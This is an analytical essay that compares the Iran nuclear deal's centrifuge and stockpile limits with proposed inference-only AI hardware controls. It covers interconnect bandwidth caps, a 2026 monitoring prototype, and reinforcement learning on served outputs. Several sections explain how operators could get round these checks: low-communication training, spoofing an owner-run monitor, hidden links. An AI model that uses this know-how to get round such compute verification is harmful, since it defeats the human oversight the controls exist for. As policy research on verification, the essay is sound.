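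Between early 2021 and May 2025, Iran installed roughly three cascades of advanced centrifuges every two months, slower than the two a month Albright had assumed for a government in a breakout. This doesn't show that the faster pace was impossible, because Iran wasn't racing and had to make most of the centrifuges first.

The changes to pipework proved easy to reverse. In May 2025 inspectors found 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges at Fordow, the same number the deal had left there. The centrifuges were running as three linked pairs of cascades and enriching uranium from 5 percent to 20 percent. Iran had put back the kind of linking pipes that the deal had made it remove.

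Know-how was harder to limit. After 2019 Iran learned to operate advanced machines in full cascades and to produce 60 percent uranium, and its engineers would keep that knowledge under any new agreement. On 7 December 2026, after two rounds of bombing, Iran's nuclear chief said that this home-grown expertise would allow the country to rebuild its damaged sites, as reported in PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). (PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster.)

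The IAEA has said that it will not be able to restore its continuous record of Iran's stored centrifuges, uranium ore concentrate, and production of rotors and bellows. Iran stopped letting the agency monitor these in February 2021, and in June 2022 it had the deal's remaining cameras and other monitoring equipment removed. If inspectors returned, they could count the centrifuges Iran showed them, but they would have no independent figure for how many it had made.

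Continuous monitoring was cheap by comparison. The IAEA put the full cost of verifying the deal and using the wider inspection powers under Iran's Additional Protocol at €10.4 million a year.

### From the strikes to December 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The same day, Iran told the agency that it was setting up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and planned to replace Fordow's IR-1s with IR-6s. Inspectors arranged to visit the Isfahan plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that morning and the visit never took place.

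The strikes lasted until 24 June, and the United States joined in on the 22nd. The IAEA concluded from satellite images that the strikes had caused extensive damage to both plants at Natanz and probably very significant damage at Fordow. They also hit centrifuge workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan. The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. An agreement in Cairo that September set out how inspections could resume, but Iran declared it terminated in November.

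Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions in the meantime, using a provision of the 2015 deal that let a single party bring back the old Security Council resolutions without facing a veto. The resolutions took effect again on 28 September 2025 (IAEA, 2026). They require Iran to suspend all enrichment, so its legal limit fell from 3.67 percent to zero. At the time, inspectors couldn't check whether any of Iran's centrifuges were running.

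The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after indirect US-Iranian talks in Geneva. In June, the United States and Iran agreed a memorandum meant to end the war. Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that the memorandum called on Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, in exchange for sanctions being waived but not permanently lifted. A week later, the IAEA's director general said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

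Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites. In September the four Western powers complained that the IAEA had received no information about any declared facility for three months, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The IAEA board then referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, according to FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026). FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the 2015 deal, did not expect China or Russia to support new penalties.

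In November the IAEA's director general told the board that the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Nobody outside Iran could account for the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The agency says Iran had stored some of it in tunnels at Isfahan, and satellite images from February showed regular traffic around the entrance.

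The IAEA knows just as little about the Isfahan enrichment plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency says it doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. One reason is that in 2021 Iran stopped applying a rule that requires governments to submit design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. Under the older rule, they could normally wait until 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived.

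Having 60 percent uranium makes a small hidden plant far more useful. A secret plant with 300 centrifuges, each providing 4 SWU a year, would need about four and a half years to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium, and about five weeks from 60 percent uranium. The strikes destroyed or damaged most of Iran's known enrichment capacity, but a government with this stock would need very little of that capacity to make enough for a bomb.

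### Proposals for a new limit

Qatar has proposed that the United States lift its blockade of Iranian ports and release some frozen funds, and that Iran admit inspectors to the bombed sites and reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Talks on the uranium stockpile would follow, according to the Associated Press's *Iran is reviewing proposals focusing on Tehran's nuclear program, officials say* (2026). Iran has sent its own proposal but will discuss it only after Washington meets seven demands, a senior Iranian official said in Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). On 7 December PressTV reported that Iran's Supreme Leader had not authorized talks.

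Another proposal would restore the old enrichment cap. The Yeshiva World's *MAJOR U.S. RETREAT* relays an Al Arabiya report, based on unnamed sources, that Washington had accepted a Qatari and Pakistani plan to let Iran enrich uranium up to 3.67 percent. Neither government has confirmed this.

A 3.67 percent cap would constrain Iran less now than in 2016 unless Iran also gave up its existing stock. Iran's security chief has ruled out sending enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, which leaves dilution as the obvious alternative. But if Iran used natural uranium to dilute its 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium to 3.67 percent, it would have about 8,800 kilograms, more than forty times the old stockpile cap. Dilution would help, because reaching weapons grade would then take about thirteen times as much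 enrichment work as it does now, but the stock would still contain enough U-235 for about ten bombs. To restore anything like the 2016 arrangement, Iran would have to dilute the material almost to natural uranium or export most of it.

### Did the design fail, or the politics?

Defenders of the deal make a simpler argument, that the limits held as long as both sides kept their promises. Iran's first breaches came after the United States had withdrawn the deal's main benefit to Iran. The equipment worked, and inspectors measured a stockpile about 1 percent over the limit. But Iran lost its reason to leave its centrifuges in storage when the bargain failed.

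In its June 2025 reply to the IAEA, Iran argued that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) doesn't prohibit 60 percent enrichment and that the agency was fully monitoring its stock. The first point is correct, which is why a negotiated cap was needed. The second was broadly true of the 60 percent material at the time, but the agency was not fully monitoring Iran's centrifuge production.

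Critics answer that the deal made a collapse more dangerous than it had to be. Iran kept thousands of working centrifuges, went on testing better ones and could wait for the main limits to expire. These were weaknesses in the deal's design. The record supports the complaint about advanced centrifuges in particular, since they supplied nearly nine-tenths of Iran's installed capacity by 2025. The worry about stored centrifuges has less support, because Iran made most of its advanced ones later.

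Some critics also point to Iran's secrecy about undeclared sites, which was the subject of the June 2025 finding against Iran. Limits on the plants at Natanz and Fordow could not have resolved that issue. The finding was that Iran had failed to answer inspectors' questions, which doesn't show that it broke the enrichment caps between 2016 and 2019.

Some of the deal's expiry dates have now passed. If everyone had kept to the deal, the cap of 5,060 centrifuges would have ended in January 2026, and Iran's capacity could then have grown to about 14,600 SWU a year under its long-term plan. The caps on enrichment level and stockpile would have lasted until January 2031. In reality, Iran had about four times that planned capacity by mid-2025, and a breakout time of about a week or less.

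Albright had predicted that breakout time would fall to a few days once those last caps expired. Iran came close to that point by early 2023, about eight years earlier than it would have under the deal. Critics can still argue that the deal would only have postponed the problem, and that sanctions relief would have made Iran richer and harder to pressure by 2031. The deal's defenders can reply that those eight years would have allowed time to negotiate an extension, while inspectors were in the plants and Iran had still never enriched uranium to 60 percent.

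## How could AI hardware be limited to inference?

The Iran deal limited centrifuges, the pipes between them and the uranium Iran could feed into them. Most proposals for inference-only compute focus on the network between chips. They would allow fast links inside each pod of chips but only slow ones between pods.

### Fixed sets of chips

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, proposed a "fixed set" design in January 2024. A manufacturer would build a pod from a set number of chips, and each chip would exchange data at full speed only with the others in its pod. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain how the hardware could enforce this limit. A protected component, called a root of trust, would verify the connections between the chips. The chips would also check for extra chips or altered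 firmware (the low-level software built into a device), and would stop working if they found either.

Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, though, and a pod that refuses unfamiliar chips will also refuse replacements. O'Gara and colleagues describe a looser version with an adjustable cap. Each chip would carry a cryptographic identity, check the identity of any chip that contacted it, and refuse connections beyond an agreed number. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, could raise that number. This would make it easier to replace a broken chip or authorize a larger cluster, but the system that grants permission would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to cheat.

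Later, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discussed the idea as a rule that national or international regulators could impose, and *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggested selling chips abroad in fixed sets. Fixed sets would restrict buyers more than chips with somewhat slower links.

These designs depend on new chips or at least new firmware. Scher and Thiergart's version works with chips already in use, because it changes only the networking equipment around them. Inspectors would need access to the data center, but they wouldn't have to trust anything inside the chips.

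### How slow do the links have to be?

Scher and Thiergart choose a cap by estimating how much traffic training and inference each need. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on pods of 128 H100 chips. At two bytes per gradient, each pod must send about 810 gigabytes (GB) and receive the same amount at every training step. At 6.2 seconds per step, that is 131 GB per second in each direction. A pod running the finished model needs to receive only about 85 kilobytes (KB) of text per second.

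Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic, but a developer could shrink that gap. In a method called DiLoCo, each copy of the model trains alone for many steps before the copies pool their changes. Other methods compress the gradients. Scher and Thiergart assume that each approach cuts traffic by a factor of 100 and that the savings multiply, which would bring training down to about 13 megabytes (MB) per second. They suggest a cap of 1 megabit per second (125 KB per second), which is slightly more than inference needs but would still slow this low-traffic training about a hundredfold.

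The assumed ten-thousandfold saving was extrapolated from experiments far smaller than frontier training, so it is unclear whether the full saving would hold at that scale. DiLoCo matched ordinary training on a model with 150 million weights when copies of the model trained separately for 500 steps at a time. On a model with 1.1 billion weights, it did slightly worse than ordinary training at 125 steps and worse still at 500. The compression result came from fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model.

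A developer could also split one very large model across many pods, with each pod handling a few layers and passing its intermediate results to the next. This needs less traffic than pooling gradients. But in Scher and Thiergart's example, the cap would allow only 12.5 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's training run. Even with hundredfold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

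The cap would also hinder honest users, because loading Llama through it would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart propose equipment with a fast setting that operators could use occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. If a developer tried to pool gradients during those windows, at 6.2 seconds per step each copy would train separately for nearly 28,000 steps in between, far more than the 500 in the DiLoCo experiments. Inspectors could also restrict the fast setting to incoming data, because loading a model needs traffic in only one direction.

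### Newer models leave less room

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate a smaller gap for DeepSeek-R1, with about 134 GB per second in each direction for training and 1.4 MB per second for inference. For training, they assume two bytes for each of the model's 671 billion gradients and ten seconds per step. For inference, they assume a pod of 72 chips that each handle up to 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token.

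The last two rows of this table apply Scher and Thiergart's ten-thousandfold saving to both models:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the pod | 128 | 72 |
| Training traffic, each direction | 131 GB/s | 134 GB/s |
| Tokens per chip per second in inference | About 310 | Up to 10,000 |
| Inference traffic | 85 KB/s | 1.4 MB/s |
| Training traffic compared with inference | 1.5 million times | About 93,000 times |
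| Training traffic after a ten-thousandfold saving | 13 MB/s | 13 MB/s |
| Low-traffic training compared with inference | About 150 times | About 9 times |

Training traffic is almost the same in the two cases, but inference traffic is about 17 times higher for DeepSeek-R1, mainly because each chip handles many more tokens. A cap has to allow that inference traffic. If it were set at 1.4 MB per second, the most economical training in the table would be only about nine times slower than without a cap. A three-month training run would take a little over two years, which might not deter a government that expected the agreement to last.

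These figures are rough, because the ten-second step is only an order-of-magnitude guess and few pods would reach 10,000 tokens per second from every chip. Regulators could widen the gap by requiring operators to compress text before it crosses the link. Scher and Thiergart think less than one bit per token is achievable, compared with the 16 bits assumed for DeepSeek-R1. One bit per token would cut inference traffic to about 90 KB per second and restore a gap of about 150 times. Still, a cap that looked generous for one generation of hardware might be hard to set for the next, and regulators would have to recalculate it as both inference and low-traffic training improved.

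### What one pod can train alone

A cap on links between pods does nothing about training inside a single pod. Pods can't be made very small, because they have to hold a large model. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 GB, more than the 640 GB of memory in eight H100s. Sixteen can hold it, but larger pods are more efficient, which is partly why Scher and Thiergart chose 128. (An agreement could also use small pods deliberately, to stop a country from running very large models.)

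Whether a pod of 128 chips is too big depends on what an agreement prohibits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate per chip, 128 would need three months, and in about a year they could perform 4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1.

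Pods of that size would therefore prevent training on the scale of the largest developers, who use more than 100,000 chips, but would still allow some runs that the draft treaty bans. Pods of 16 H100s would do much more to prevent those runs but would make inference less efficient.

Besides using pods, the draft treaty would have inspectors monitor any cluster above its limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. As under IAEA safeguards, a country could keep using its chips if inspectors could confirm that the chips weren't being used to train prohibited models. Inspectors would have continuing physical access at first, while members developed tamper-resistant chip mechanisms that would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

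### The 2026 prototype

In July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a small working version of an interconnect limit. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100s, an older chip. An Ethernet link joined the servers, so each one stood in for a pod. Software on each server counted the data crossing the link and raised an alarm if the rate passed 1 MB per second or the total passed 2 GB in an hour.

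They then ran different kinds of work and measured the traffic between the nodes:

| Work | Traffic between nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two small language models | 2–3 GB/s |
| Training with DiLoCo | Mostly none, with spikes of 150–200 MB/s |
| Generating images | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Generating text | About 10 KB/s |

Ordinary training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text generation. The gap is partly due to the light load in the text tests. In one test, the model answered only one query every two seconds, far fewer than a production pod would handle.

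The image test partly addresses Scher and Thiergart's concern that a cap might rule out images and video. Images stayed under the 1 MB limit, including at a rate of one every two seconds, but Scher and Thiergart's stricter cap of 125 KB would have slowed image transfers considerably. A node that sent 700 KB per second for a full hour would also exceed the hourly limit. Short videos were less of a problem because the chips took so long to generate each one that transfers were far apart.

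Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to train without setting off the alarm by using DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still set off the alarm.

The bursts made this run easy to catch, but sending the data more evenly wouldn't have hidden it. Sending 10 TB at 2 GB per second takes about an hour and a half. Spread over the same time, 100 GB would average about 20 MB per second, still 20 times the limit. If the limit had been a hard cap, sending the 100 GB would have taken about 28 hours. A developer might accept that delay for a small model, but a twentyfold slowdown would be much harder to accept for a run that already takes months.

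Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their prototype proves little. Production clusters often run one model on dozens of chips spread over many nodes, while the prototype had four chips and ran models small enough for one or two. They didn't test it on reinforcement learning, on methods that train only a small share of the weights, or on training small enough to stay inside one node. They also left out research experiments, which use a large share of AI companies' chips, and other uses such as weather simulation. Even permitted inference exceeded the limit at the start, when the model loaded onto the chips.

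The monitor also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts until they added up to the hourly total, and it watched only the channels that the tests used. Its biggest weakness is that the software runs on the owner's machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable" and write that an average developer could hide violations without much effort. The prototype shows that traffic can distinguish training from inference when the owner reports it honestly, but it is much weaker evidence that this method would catch a government that wanted to cheat.

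### Alarms, throttles and missing links

The prototype used a monitored threshold, which lets all traffic through and raises an alarm when there is too much. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that an AI developer and an outside verifier agree on a limit, normally 1 to 10 megabits per second. The developer would install the verifier's software and vouch for its readings, either by promise or with cryptographic evidence from the hardware. Setting this up might take a couple of person-weeks. Because frontier training runs last for weeks or months, the alarm would give plenty of warning, though there would be no warning if the readings were falsified.

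A limiter restricts traffic between chips even when no one is monitoring it, but deciding where to put it is difficult. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the software that manages a cluster has information about how the whole cluster is connected, but the owner may be able to tamper with it cheaply. Chips and network switches may be harder to alter, but they typically have information only about the devices directly connected to them. One solution would be for every chip to encrypt the data it sends, so that whoever issues the decryption keys controls which chips can work together. Nvidia's H100 can already encrypt some of its traffic, but it probably needs extra hardware to encrypt traffic on the fastest links between chips.

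Amodo, a group working on verification technology, built a limiter in 2026 that runs on network cards with their own processors. This improves on software that runs on the owner's servers, but inspectors would still have to check that nobody had reprogrammed the cards or routed traffic around them.

A third approach is to leave out the fast links. To restore them, the owner would have to install equipment that an inspector or camera could see, rather than just change a setting. Ordinary network cables are too fast for the remaining slow links, because even basic Ethernet usually carries at least 1 gigabit per second, a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's cap. Manufacturers would have to make slower equipment, and inspectors would have to monitor its supply so that nobody substituted faster parts. Scher and Thiergart's main design is a compromise that uses a physical switch with a fast and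 a slow position, which inspectors can check by eye.

Hidden links could remain after the visible ones are removed. A connection no faster than a 5G phone's could be enough for some distributed training, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal Faraday cage to block radio signals. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a cheater might need only a few compromised devices to carry combined gradients between clusters, whereas some other controls would force a cheater to tamper with every chip. Inspectors who checked a random sample of pods could easily miss those few devices.

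Better training methods threaten all of these limits, especially alarms. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that low-communication training can make each machine's traffic look like ordinary work unrelated to AI, in which case an alarm would be useless because nobody could tell what should set it off. A hard cap would still slow such training as long as the training needed more traffic than inference, even if nobody recognized it.

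### Chips that can only run models

A chip that can't train models at all would be a more permanent limit. Some existing chips specialize in inference and lack the operations for backpropagation, the calculation that works backward through a model to find the gradients. This makes training on them awkward, but their designers were aiming for fast inference. Scher and Thiergart expect that a capable government could work around the missing operations.

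Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone can build a chip that stays useless for training even as training methods change, and say it may be "effectively impossible". Developing and testing one would take at least two years, and such chips would do little for an agreement until they made up a large share of the world's AI chips. The prospects are better within a single country, because companies have fewer resources than governments and more reason to fear whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart expect that interconnect limits could be ready sooner, in less than two years.

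### Could a country use these limits now?

Perrigo (2026) reports in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that only a small group of engineers is working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. David (in Somerville) (2026), writing as a non-expert in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, points out that the tools aren't ready, so a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Better tools would let the data centers turn back on.

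Crude interconnect limits could be an exception. Scher and Thiergart say simply unplugging cables would work, although they don't recommend it as a long-term solution. With inspectors on site, a country might be able to keep some text services running that way while engineers developed proper equipment. The services would probably be less efficient, and the inspectors would have to search for hidden links by hand.

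An interconnect limit also can't show which model a pod is running. Identifying the model requires inspecting the content of the traffic, for example by recording a sample of the model's answers and recomputing them on trusted machines. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in such checks, including a plan called AI 2040 that would verify inference first and training later. Lui supports the work but warns against relying on it alone. If verifiers could also check that a training run followed agreed rules, an agreement could permit some training, though checking training is arguably a harder technical problem.

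## Is there a compute equivalent of low-enriched fuel?

The conversion of reactors to low-enriched fuel is the most encouraging nuclear precedent for capped AI hardware. Operators gave up fuel that could go into a bomb and kept reactors that did much the same science. The owner of a capped cluster would make a similar trade, giving up fast links between pods but keeping the ability to serve models. For honest users, this could work at least as well as it did with reactors. But the cap is a weaker barrier than low-enriched fuel, mainly because a model can produce data for further training just by answering questions.

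### A line that moves

The 20 percent enrichment threshold for uranium is based on how much material a chain reaction needs, which has not changed since 1954. A bandwidth threshold for AI hardware is based on training methods, which developers keep changing.

Google researchers give a recent example in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). In the original DiLoCo, all copies of a model exchange their changes at once. The new method splits the model into fragments and sends them at different times, which smooths out the bursts that revealed DiLoCo in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype. A central program merges whatever has arrived, without waiting for slow or broken groups of chips. For a model with 5 billion weights, the bandwidth needed to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

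That is still about 105 MB per second, or roughly 100 times the prototype's limit. But Google wanted training to survive hardware failures, not to get around a limit. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, a conventional run did useful work 40 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for a run divided into 16 groups. Developers therefore have ordinary commercial reasons to reduce the bandwidth that training needs, which would weaken a bandwidth limit, whereas power station operators can't change how much uranium a bomb needs.

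*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Ramiah and colleagues' warning that networking restrictions are "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now be done with a hundredth of the bandwidth. It also notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on hardware spread across continents, although it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier training.

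The best reply is that the uranium line is also partly a convention, shaped by commercial concerns as well as physics. It has been useful because it leaves a margin, since a chain reaction needs far more uranium enriched to just under 20 percent than uranium at weapons grade. A bandwidth cap can leave a margin too. Scher and Thiergart set theirs on the assumption that developers would cut training traffic ten-thousandfold, which is far more than a hundredfold saving or Google's saving of about 240-fold.

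That answers the objection for now, but the bandwidth margin, unlike the uranium margin, can shrink. An agreement would therefore work better if it specified a method for recalculating the cap instead of a fixed number.

The history of the 20 percent line also suggests a second condition, because the Atomic Energy Commission originally accepted exports up to that level only in small quantities. For a bandwidth cap, the matching quantity is the number of pods. A thousand slow pods can do more training together than ten can, so a cap that is safe for a small cluster may be too loose for a very large one.

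### Fuel runs out, but chips stay

A research reactor uses up its fuel, so its owner has to keep going back to a supplier who can refuse to provide more, whereas a capped cluster needs little more than electricity and spare parts to keep running.

A capped cluster also differs from a converted reactor in that it keeps all of its full-strength chips on site, much as an unconverted reactor with a locked fuel store keeps its HEU. A government that wanted to train a model would only have to reconnect the chips. Once a converted reactor's HEU has left, the owner would need an enrichment plant to make more from the new fuel.

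However, chips wear out or become outdated. According to the notes to a draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they typically last only a few years, and few companies could supply replacements. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the advanced processors in them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce those processors, and two or three companies dominate the supply of specialized memory. Suppliers could therefore refuse new chips to a country that removed its caps.

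A country's need for replacement chips gives other governments some power over it, but cutting off the supply works slowly. Suppose chips last five years and a country replaces a fifth of them each year. If suppliers cut the country off on the day it removed its caps, it would still have about 95 percent of its chips at the end of a three-month training run. Old chips would also stay competitive for longer if an agreement had stopped everyone else from training larger models.

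The threat is weaker still against a country that makes its own chips. Reactor conversion similarly went badly in Russia, which makes its own HEU. To address this, the treaty notes propose a presumption of approval for chip sales to member states but not for sales of chipmaking equipment, because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

### Weights as a stock

Any site that serves a model also holds its weights, which a developer can train further. The weights resemble a stock of partly enriched uranium, but they are much harder to limit.

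A kilogram of enriched uranium can go into only one bomb, so it made sense to cap Iran's stock at 300 kilograms of gas. One copy of a model's weights is as useful as a thousand, since the owner can make more at almost no cost. Sending a model abroad removes it only if no copy stays behind. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. Weights are harder to track because they are easy to store and move. Those of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, fit on a portable drive.

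Some model weights are public. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

How much of a head start do weights provide? The closest equivalent to completed enrichment work is the share of a model's total training compute that the developer has already spent when post-training begins. (Post-training is everything after pretraining, and today it is largely reinforcement learning.)

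| Starting point | Final product | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium at 3.67 percent | Weapons-grade uranium | 73 percent |
| Uranium at 20 percent | Weapons-grade uranium | 92 percent |
| Pretrained DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | More than 99 percent |
| Pretrained DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 2025 | At most about 91 percent |
| Base model of Composer 1.5 | Composer 1.5 | Less than 50 percent |
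| Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2.5 | About 15 percent |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million chip-hours in total, of which only 5,000 were for post-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training compute budget of more than 10 percent of the compute used for pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, until post-training had used more compute than pretraining. Cursor's *Composer* product page reports that 85 percent of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning.

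Cursor's figures may not be typical. Composer is a specialized coding model, and the 85 percent includes some further pretraining. In experiments on much smaller models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning was well below Cursor's but rose with model size, from about 20 percent at 50 million weights to 28 percent at 680 million.

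By this measure, pretrained models were once closer to the finished product than uranium enriched to 20 percent is to weapons grade. Some are now further from the finished product than ordinary reactor fuel is from weapons grade. This greater distance is less reassuring than it sounds, because much of the remaining work is now reinforcement learning, which suits capped hardware far better than pretraining does.

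Weights also differ from uranium because they save work only for a developer who builds on the same model. Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute, and Composer 2.5's weights won't let it skip that pretraining. Still, a developer can make a lot of progress with one base model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, and for 18 months its models improved through post-training alone. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop in compute partly to OpenAI's decision to prioritize post-training. A rule based only on total training compute would have treated GPT-5 as less of a concern than GPT-4.5.

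However, weights can't be run without chips, and inspectors can count chips. Capping the bandwidth of links would also make weights harder to steal, since copying Llama's weights out under Scher and Thiergart's cap would take about 75 days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic's security measures already include bandwidth limits for this purpose. But such limits don't stop the owner from carrying the weights out on a drive.

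An agreement could instead limit which models a site may hold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first loading weights onto a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them before passing them to the cluster. A limit on which models could pass this check would be the closest equivalent to Iran's 3.67 percent enrichment cap. It would be harder to apply, because inspectors can measure enrichment with an instrument, but no single measurement shows how dangerous a model is.

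### When permitted answers become training data

The share of U-235 in LEU fuel falls as a reactor burns it, so the reactor doesn't turn it into HEU. Inference leaves a model's weights unchanged, but the outputs can be the main input to training that changes them.

Reinforcement learning alternates between the model's attempts at tasks and updates to its weights, which the copies making the attempts then have to load. The attempts are ordinary inference, and they take up much of the time:

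- *RL in the Wild* (2025) found that they took more than 80 percent of running time for coding tasks, but only 30 to 40 percent for some video tasks.
- *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured 49 percent for a model with 32 billion weights, and 58 percent when the answers were longer.

An inspector who monitored chip utilization might not notice reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak capacity, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining, because so much of it is inference.

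Reinforcement learning also produces less network traffic than pretraining. In pretraining, the copies of the model update their weights after every batch of data. Reinforcement learning involves many more passes through the model for each update, so the copies synchronize less often, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains. *RollArt* (2025) divides the remaining traffic into attempts, which travel in small packets, and updated weights, which need a lot of bandwidth. A bandwidth cap would mainly obstruct the updated weights.

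Developers have found ways to shrink the weight transfers too. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that sending all the weights of a model with only 8 billion took over 100 seconds on a decentralized network. But each step of reinforcement learning changes the weights only slightly, so a developer can send just the differences. When Cursor trained Composer 2, the differences for a trillion-weight model compressed to "a handful of gigabytes" per step. Clusters in the United States and Europe generated the attempts and downloaded each update from ordinary cloud storage, so they didn't need a direct connection to the training cluster.

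The next table gives estimated times for such transfers under the two proposed caps, assuming two bytes per weight, two bytes per token, and 5 GB for a compressed update.

| Transfer | Size | At 1 MB per second | At 125 KB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights of a trillion-weight model | About 2 TB | 24 days | 6 months |
| Compressed update | 5 GB | 1.4 hours | 11 hours |
| One billion tokens of output | 2 GB | 33 minutes | 4.4 hours |

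Cursor already trains on a cycle that could tolerate delays like these. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with Composer, turns the users' reactions into scores, adjusts all of the model's weights, tests the result and releases it, all in about five hours. A cap of 1 MB per second would lengthen that cycle but wouldn't prevent it, and the stricter cap would stretch it to most of a day or longer. The gains were modest (in one test, dissatisfied replies from users fell by about 3 percent), but the company was serving its customers throughout, and an inspector would have seen nothing else.

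Memory is the first of two practical obstacles that make this harder on capped hardware. Common methods of calculating updates need around 16 bytes per weight, or about 16 terabytes for a trillion-weight model, while a pod of 128 H100s holds about 10. Pods of newer chips hold more, so an agreement might have to limit memory per pod as well as the number of chips.

The other obstacle affects models that send each token through only a few of their many internal "experts". DeepSeek found it crucial for stable training to reuse the experts chosen during inference when calculating the update, and Cursor did something similar. This requires the inference pods to report which experts handled each token at every layer. For a model like Kimi K2.5, that means hundreds of numbers per token, or roughly 500 GB for a billion tokens, which would take about six days to send at 1 MB per second. Developers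 might find a way to compress these records or do without them, as they did with the weights.

Plutonium is the closer nuclear parallel. A reactor running lawfully on LEU produces plutonium in normal operation. Governments have generally accepted such reactors and controlled the steps that turn used fuel into bomb material. The Iran deal, for example, required Iran to send used fuel from Arak abroad.

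In reinforcement learning, the step to control is the weight update. If the trusted server let a site load new weights only once a month, nobody could run a five-hour cycle there. Jackson and colleagues keep the cycle short so that the model they are training is nearly the same as the one that produced the data. Training on attempts from a month-old version would work much less well. Honest operators would lose only the ability to release improvements more often than once a month.

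This rule wouldn't stop anyone from saving the outputs and using them to train a model elsewhere. DeepSeek did something similar internally when it trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, then used their outputs to train its final model. It found that models trained this way nearly matched the specialists. Iran could have given up its plutonium by shipping away its used fuel, but an operator who hands over text can always keep a copy.

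Others doubt that reinforcement learning can improve models enough to matter. Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that it gives a model far less information per unit of compute than pretraining does. The model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single score, whereas in pretraining it learns from every token. If Ord is right, a country confined to reinforcement learning would improve its models slowly and at great expense. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast.

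OpenAI's 18 months of progress on one base model also suggest that the gains from reinforcement learning can be large, whatever resources they require. An agreement that capped links but ignored reinforcement learning would leave open one of the main ways developers now improve their models.

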